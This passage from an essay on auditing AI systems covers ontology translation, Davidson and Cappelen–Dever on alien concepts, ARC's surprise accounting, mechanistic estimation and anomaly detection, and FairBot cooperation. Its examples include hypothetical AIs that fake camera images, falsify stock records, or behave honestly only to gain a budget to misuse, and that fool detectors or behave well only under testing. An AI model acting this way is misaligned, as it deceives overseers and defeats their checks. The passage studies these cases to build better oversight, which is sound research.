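Even a correct translation can't supply information that the predictor doesn't represent. *Is ELK enough?* describes cases in which the diamond's position is unambiguous and the plan contains enough information to work it out, but a direct translator would report that the diamond was safe regardless of where it was. If a predictor has learned only to predict camera images, keeping track of a diamond that will never affect them again would do little to improve its predictions. The section "Checking a network without understanding it" examines the Alignment Research Center's later proposal to ask only whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason.

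### A goal in a corridor

The auditor's own goal also has to be stated in some set of concepts. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what an agent should do if it replaces the ontology in which its goal was defined. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. A goal defined only by sensor readings could avoid the problem, because the readings stay the same when the ontology changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the agent might manipulate the readings, as in the vault example.

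In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five locations. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the five locations to the four, and a map back, that make the two models behave as similarly as possible. Translating a location into the other model, taking a step there and translating back should give nearly the same result as taking the step directly.

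A computer search matched the first two of the five locations to the first two of the four, and the last two to the last two. It split the middle location almost equally between locations 2 and 3. If U(t) is the value the agent places on location t in the old model, the value of location s in the new one is the average

U′(s) = Σ φ(t|s) U(t),

where φ(t|s) is the probability that s corresponds to t. De Blanc applied this to the goal of standing at the right end, and the result was exactly what one would hope for. Other goals don't translate as cleanly with the same maps:

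| Goal | Values in the other model, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Right end of four | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Location 2 of four | 0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Middle of five | 0, 0.27, 0.28, 0 |

The 0.5 in the second row reflects a real ambiguity. An agent that starts at the left end and steps right once reaches the second of the five locations, while one that starts at the right end and steps left twice reaches the middle one. The four-location model places both in location 2.

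In the third row, the reader has the cruder model. The other system's goal is to stand only in the exact middle, but to this reader it seems to have a weak preference for two places, neither worth more than 0.28. An auditor could easily dismiss this as noise. A reader whose concepts are coarser than the other system's can therefore overlook a strong goal even with the best available translation.

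De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies. It also requires complete tables of both models, which nobody has for a neural network. Natural latents would at least guarantee that a translation exists between two systems that share them.

### Whether an untranslatable scheme makes sense

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argues that the idea of a completely untranslatable set of concepts doesn't make sense. This bears on the worry that an AI's concepts might be too foreign to translate into ours or an auditor's. A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a system of categories that gives form to experience. Davidson identifies schemes with languages, so two languages express the same scheme if each translates into the other. A completely foreign scheme would be a language with no significant part that we could translate.

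Davidson believes that any evidence that we can't interpret an activity is also evidence that it isn't language. He thinks this claim needs an argument, so he looks for some other way to recognise a conceptual scheme. People usually describe schemes as either organising the world or fitting it.

Organising requires separate things to organise. Someone can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it, such as shoes and shirts. If we say that a foreign language groups objects differently than ours does, we already assume that it refers to the same objects, so we should be able to translate much of it.

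For a conceptual scheme, fitting all possible evidence seems to be the same as being true. A foreign scheme would then be one that is largely true but untranslatable. Davidson replies that we don't understand truth in a language apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth, which requires a theory for German to imply statements like "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", where "snow is white" translates the German sentence. We couldn't write such a statement for any sentence of a language we couldn't translate at all.

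Davidson's treatment of partial failure is more useful to an auditor. Suppose a friend sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, which is another kind of two-masted boat. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, the better explanation is that they use the word differently, not that they mistook the boat. Interpreters must always start by assuming that a speaker is right about most things, which Davidson calls charity. No general principle determines whether a remaining difference is in beliefs or in concepts.

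The vault's AI raises the same problem. Suppose one of its features is active both when the diamond is in the vault and when a fake has replaced it. The feature might represent that the diamond is present, which would make the AI wrong about the fake, or only that something looks like the diamond, which would make it right. The principle of charity favours the second reading, but it could mislead an auditor if the AI had been fooled. How the rest of the network uses the feature may help decide between the two readings.

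Davidson also imagines that we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we could know that the Saturnian was really translating. The Saturnian might tell us so, but we would then wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian. A company would have the same difficulty with an AI auditor that interpreted another AI in terms no person could follow. The company could test the auditor on systems whose goals it already knew, but it would need some other reason to trust the auditor on other systems.

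Davidson's argument is about when we could have reason to say that a conceptual scheme exists, and one might exist without our having any such reason. He would answer that this possibility has no clear content. But researchers studying a neural network have evidence other than speech. For example, the garbled text from early natural language autoencoders carried information that no person could read. Davidson could reply that tree rings also carry information without being a language or expressing concepts. That may be enough to defend his claim about language, but a safety auditor has to worry about any internal state that guides behaviour, whether or not it counts as a concept.

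### Contents that may be foreign to us

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever disagree with Davidson more directly in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024). They imagine an AI that searches hospital records, weather data and much else to explain why people in a community are dying younger. It finds a crucial factor and points to some patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease nobody has named, or it might not fit any of our categories.

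The view that we can always translate faces two objections. The first is that we might recognise that a system is classifying things intelligently and still find that none of our categories match its own. Davidson can accept a local failure of this kind, because we would describe it using objects that we and the system both recognise. The second objection is more serious. Davidson's method works out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together, so it applies only to something that has beliefs, and an AI may have none.

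Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, distinguishes three possibilities that are often conflated in this discussion. A system might have odd categories, like the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before it. It might build its sentences from parts that are neither names nor descriptions. Or its statements might not be capable of being true or false. Eklund calls only the second and third "alien", and thinks both are possible, mainly because he has found no good argument against them. He also warns that a language can look more foreign than it is. For example, "mortal senile wise" isn't an English sentence, but another language could easily use it to say that something is mortal, senile and wise.

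*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) defends the more radical view that language models lack the intentions that words need to have meaning. If so, a model's output strictly speaking contains nothing to translate. The problem of the vault would remain, because the auditor wants to know what the predictor's internal state shows about the diamond, whatever the predictor's words mean.

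Cappelen and Dever think we could often communicate more loosely even where translation fails. One method is bridging, finding a concept of ours that does a similar job. For example, "ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they differ in meaning, but a listener who treats one as the other will usually understand well enough. An auditor could likewise ask what job a feature does in the system's choices.

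The other method is integration, in which we adopt the foreign concept ourselves. We could introduce the word "gloobish" to mean "has whatever property the AI picks out when its red light flashes". But this gives us little more than a way to point at the property. Cappelen and Dever would prefer "gloobish" to mean the property itself, but they are unsure what that would require. The warehouse AI's knowledge of feature 4,071 is likewise little more than a way to point at it. The AI can record the feature's direction, pass it to another system and intervene on it without knowing what an increase in the feature would do to the shelves.

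These arguments support only a weak form of the middle position. To judge whether the other system's goal conflicts with the reader's own concerns, the reader needs some reliable connection between the two. That connection can be partial, and it can rely on a concept that has a similar role but not the same meaning.

### Readers that learned from human text

For current systems, translating into the reader's concepts may be much the same as translating into human concepts. The verbalizers, activation oracles and decoders described earlier all began as language models trained largely on human writing. They already had human concepts, so a successful audit by one of them can't show whether those concepts were necessary. Cappelen and Dever add that people build AI systems to make distinctions useful to people, such as whether a tumour is malignant, so much of what these systems do is familiar.

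But training an AI on human text doesn't guarantee that it has human concepts. Cappelen and Dever point out that when an AI writes "Lucie is high risk", it doesn't follow that its output means that Lucie is high risk. Eklund suggests that an AI that learns language differently from people could master English, yet if it developed its own language, that language could have quite a different structure.

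Such a reader could also fail in the same way as the human simulator. It has been trained extensively to predict what people would write, so it might describe another network's activations in the way a person would find natural. Christiano and colleagues worry that as language models improve, it will become harder to tell whether they are expressing their own beliefs or predicting what a human would say. To separate the reader's concepts from human concepts, researchers would need a capable reader that had learned little or nothing from people. Even that might not separate them very far, since AlphaZero learned chess that way and probes still found many human concepts in it.

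### What two AIs would have to agree on

Agreements between AIs also require each side to know what the other has promised. Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. We can't give an AI exactly that rule unless it has the concepts of injury and harm. They suggest looking for one of the AI's own concepts that depends on facts about human flourishing, and using that instead.

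The corridor shows what can go wrong if two systems only appear to share a term. Suppose an agent with the four-location model promises an agent with the five-location model never to stop in location 3. The second agent wants the middle of the corridor kept clear, and calls it location 3. The first agent starts at the right end, takes two steps left and stops. It has kept its promise by its own count, which puts it in location 2, but broken it by the other agent's count, which puts it in location 3. The sensors can't settle the dispute, because they show only that the agent isn't at an end.

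The two sides don't have to state their whole goals. In Yudkowsky's paperclip example, the designer never learns what the checker wants. But both must understand what counts as a share of the universe, and the checker must be able to tell whether such a share would let it make paperclips. The checker must also connect the designer's promise to how the designer works, since otherwise the promise is its only evidence.

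How closely the two sides' concepts must match depends on how they use the agreement. People communicate well enough with concepts that are only similar, because they seldom encounter cases where the concepts differ. An AI that would gain from such a case may search for one, just as the vault's AI could find the one plan that fooled the camera. The two systems could therefore need a more exact common language than people usually do. Systems trained on human text could start with English and define its terms more precisely where they expected disputes. People could then read the agreement too, but only because English was convenient for the two systems. People would still have to check that each system used the words in their ordinary sense.

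## Checking a network without understanding it

The warehouse AI might not need to know the purchasing agent's goal. If it only has to decide whether to rely on the agent, it could estimate how often the agent would leave a shelf empty and decide whether that risk is acceptable. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to make this kind of check possible for neural networks. Separate work on programs that read each other's source code suggests how two agents could cooperate without either learning what the other wants.

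### Explanations written for an algorithm

Estimating how often a system fails by running it on random inputs and counting the failures takes too long if failures are rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical "catastrophe detector" that labels an output catastrophic only if three separate tests are all positive, and each test is positive one time in a million. If someone examined the system and found that the three results were independent, the rate of catastrophes would be 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that rate by counting would take about 10¹⁸ trials, but estimating the three separate rates would take only about three million.

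A person can follow that explanation, but ARC expects the structure of real networks to be far too complicated for people to follow. So it wants explanations in a formal language that an algorithm can use. Such an explanation could be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) argues that finding an explanation people can understand is likely to be much harder than finding any explanation at all. This programme is therefore the most direct attempt to build the machine reader described in premise 4, which doesn't need human concepts.

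A proof has to assume the worst about how a network's parts interact, as the compact proofs did. For these explanations, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* instead proposes assuming that the parts don't interact unless someone has pointed out an interaction. In the same way, someone who has found no pattern in the digits of π can estimate that a tenth of them are zeros, and revise the estimate if a pattern turns up. For the network in the compact-proofs study, an explanation of this kind gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But these estimates aren't guaranteed to be right, and a deceptive system may contain an interaction that nobody has found.

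### Counting surprise

ARC judges an explanation by adding the bits needed to state it to the bits of surprise that remain once it is known, a method it calls surprise accounting. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit has two halves that use the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total is 256 bits.

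Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of the four combinations of its two inputs, so specifying each TRUE output now takes only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

Comparing the two halves place by place also shows that their NOT gates differ at the 8 places next to the inputs and match at the other 7, which takes 15 bits to record. This pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree and raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78125, a gain that barely justifies the 15 bits. Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Recording this takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates.

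| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last row leaves no surprise because the patterns together make one half the negation of the other. For example, if the top half were "A and B", the bottom half would be "not A, or not B", which is true whenever the top half is false. One half is always true, so the final OR always gives TRUE.

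Under surprise accounting, as under the minimum description length principle, a table of outputs counts as the explanation of a network that has memorised facts, provided that no other explanation has a lower total surprise. ARC knew it could stop searching at 23 bits because it had built the circuit itself, by choosing one half at random and negating it. For a trained network, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

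An explanation doesn't score better for being readable. People can follow the patterns in the circuit, but for real networks, ARC wants to find explanations using gradient descent, the method used to train networks. It would adjust each explanation's settings until the total surprise is as low as possible.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

In 2025 ARC set itself a concrete target called the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for every kind of network, some algorithm can use the weights and a suitable explanation to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random trials can with the same amount of computation. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic". ARC has not formally defined this term, but it roughly means that the algorithm never assumes unchecked cases resemble checked ones.

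For example, suppose a network has ten on-or-off inputs, which makes 1,024 combinations, and the only available explanation predicts an average output of 0. An algorithm tries 100 combinations, and the output is 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic algorithm has to keep predicting 0 for the untested combinations until an explanation gives a reason to expect ones there, so its estimate is 100/1,024, or about 0.1. This makes sense for a system that may behave well only when someone is testing it, though it seems perverse for an honest one.

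*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) met the target for one class of simple networks with random weights. The idea is easiest to see in a single unit that adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another and replaces negative totals with zero. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, the total follows it too, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. We can then calculate the unit's average output without running it, and the answer is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging the unit's outputs over 10,000 random inputs would typically give an estimate that is off by about 0.006.

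The method repeats this kind of calculation layer by layer. After the first layer the distributions are no longer exact bell curves, so it also tracks numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones measure how units vary together, and the higher ones measure departures from the bell curve. In networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the method often takes longer to run than sampling.

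The results for rare events matter most for safety. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent, using about as much computation as 5,695 random trials. Sampling with that many trials does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods competitive with sampling for several other random problems, including one about random logical formulas.

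When ARC opened a public contest to improve the method, it acknowledged that its own versions "break down as the depth grows". The contest's first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an AI-assisted survey of the published entries, reports that the leading ones ran each network on a carefully chosen set of inputs. One team cut the cumulant method's error by 77 percent, but the error was still about eight times that of running the network on well-chosen inputs. The same team did better by combining the approaches, using a cumulant-based estimate of an early layer to correct the results from chosen inputs, which reduced the error by 17.6 percent.

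The second phase should suit the cumulant method better. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) specifies networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. L/n falls from 1/8 in the first phase to 1/64 in the second.

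### What ARC has yet to find

All these networks were untrained, so they had no goals to infer. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method would miss them. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. The second step would be a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights.

Michael Winer of ARC wrote in June 2026 that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this second kind. One idea is to explain a network with a short program that would reproduce it. For AlphaZero, the program would in principle need only the rules of some board games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. But running it would mean repeating all of the training, so the explanation might also need longer programs that run faster.

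In theory, a network can also contain planted behaviours that no efficient method could find by examining the network after training. ARC therefore plans to build its explanations during training. If the warehouse AI had to do the same, it would need a record of the purchasing agent's training, which the agent's owner might refuse to share.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who now directs ARC again, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity, to which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

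A critic might say that ARC has only moved the hard part of the problem to finding explanations. ARC replied in 2022 that once someone defines "explanation" precisely, finding one becomes a search with a clear test of success, which is progress even if the search turns out to be too hard. The matching sampling principle provides part of such a test, since anyone can check whether an estimate is as accurate as sampling. But ARC's reply is incomplete until someone defines "mechanistic".

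### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

ARC has also proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which doesn't require a list of possible failures. The method first finds an explanation for why the network produces its usual output in cases that people trust. It then flags any new output that this explanation doesn't account for.

Suppose the purchasing agent reports an order as complete when an internal total reaches 5, and two parts of the network contribute to that total. In 1,000 trusted orders, the first part always contributed 5 and the second 0. In a new order, the first contributes 0 and the second 5. The report is the same, so someone who read only the reports would notice nothing. The detector would flag the order, even if nobody knew that the first part responds to deliveries and the second to opportunities to alter the stock records. In the vault, the same method might distinguish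 a plan that protects the diamond from one that fakes the camera image.

Real networks aren't neatly divided into two parts, and every new input differs in some way from all the trusted ones. A detector therefore needs a rule for deciding when a difference amounts to a different reason. According to Winer, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it "on the back burner".

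Even a perfect detector would find only what is unusual. An agent that changes supplier for the first time because a factory has burned down is acting for a new reason, but not a hostile one. If one order in 100 involved a new reason and one in 100,000 was an attempt to mislead the company, the detector would raise about 1,000 alarms for every real attempt. The company could cancel every flagged order if cancelling cost little. Otherwise someone would have to work out the agent's reasons, which is the interpretation the method was meant to avoid.

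A hostile motive can also be behind the trusted orders. Suppose the agent filled them all honestly, but only to win a larger budget that it could later misuse. That motive is then part of the correct explanation of the trusted orders, so it would not be an anomaly in a later order. The detector might still catch the betrayal if the betrayal depended on something new, such as the agent's calculation that it could now get away with misusing the budget. But the explanation of the trusted orders would have to be detailed enough to show that this calculation had played no part in them, or had come out differently.

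### Agents that read each other's source code

Two agents that can read each other's code may be able to cooperate without any account of each other's goals. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets one more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players who choose independently both defect and get 1 each.

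In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If one player submitted anything else, the other's program would defect and the player who switched would get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Because the program only compares text, an extra space in one player's copy would make both programs defect.

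*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison with a proof. The paper's agent, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other agent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, and two versions of it can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways.

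Two FairBots will cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so mutual defection would seem just as consistent. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which states that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and P will be true. The proof system can verify this reasoning from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, which means both FairBots find the proofs they need and cooperate.

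The theorem itself depends on a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S is provable, then P is true."

1. Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove what S states. It can also check the proof of S, and so prove that S is provable. Putting these together, it can prove P.
2. By assumption, if P is provable then P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
3. That is exactly what S states, so the first two steps amount to a proof of S.
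4. Since S is provable, P is true. The system can carry out all these steps itself, so it can prove P.

Yudkowsky co-wrote the paper. FairBot gives a precise basis for his later claim about AIs that reason about each other's code, at least in this simple game, where neither agent learns the other's goals.

The argument depends on an explicit rule in FairBot's code, "if you find a proof, cooperate", which both searches can use. A large trained network contains no such line, so a proof would have to show that its billions of weights together implement such a rule. The compact proofs established something comparable only for very small networks. FairBot also defects if it finds no proof, so two partners willing to cooperate would defect against each other if their code were too complicated to analyse. They couldn't avoid the problem by running each other's code, because each run would have to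 wait for the other to finish. Replacing the proof with one of ARC's heuristic explanations might make the search easier, but it would leave FairBot unprotected, since a partner could exploit any pattern the explanation missed.

Two AIs might do better to enforce their agreement with a small program that both could verify. The program could enforce the agreement only for actions it controlled, and each AI would need to be sure that the code it had read was the code that would run.

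### Who decides what counts as failure

In the prisoner's dilemma, "cooperate" is one of two possible outputs. Outside the game, someone has to define what counts as cooperating. Similarly, estimating the failure rate requires a definition of failure, and using an anomaly detector requires someone to decide which cases to trust.

In ARC's scheme, the catastrophe detector, which might be a group of language models that investigate each output, defines what counts as a failure. No one needs to understand the explanation of the network, but the estimate of the failure rate is only as good as the detector. If the detector accepts falsified stock reports, even a perfect estimate will put the failure rate near zero while the shelves are empty. ARC recognises that a system smarter than the detector could fool it in this way.

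Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align a system to. He points out that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well, and finds it more plausible to have an AI defer to what its user would conclude later. Training would then have to reward the AI for making the world better by the user's eventual judgment, but not for influencing that judgment. Winer describes this as an unsolved technical problem.

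The definition doesn't have to use human concepts. The warehouse AI could define failure as a stock level below ten in its own ontology. It would have to translate the consequences of the agent's actions, but it wouldn't have to work out what the agent's feature 4,071 represents. Consequences such as the price and quantity on an order form are easy to translate, but the stock on a shelf is harder if the agent can make empty shelves look full.
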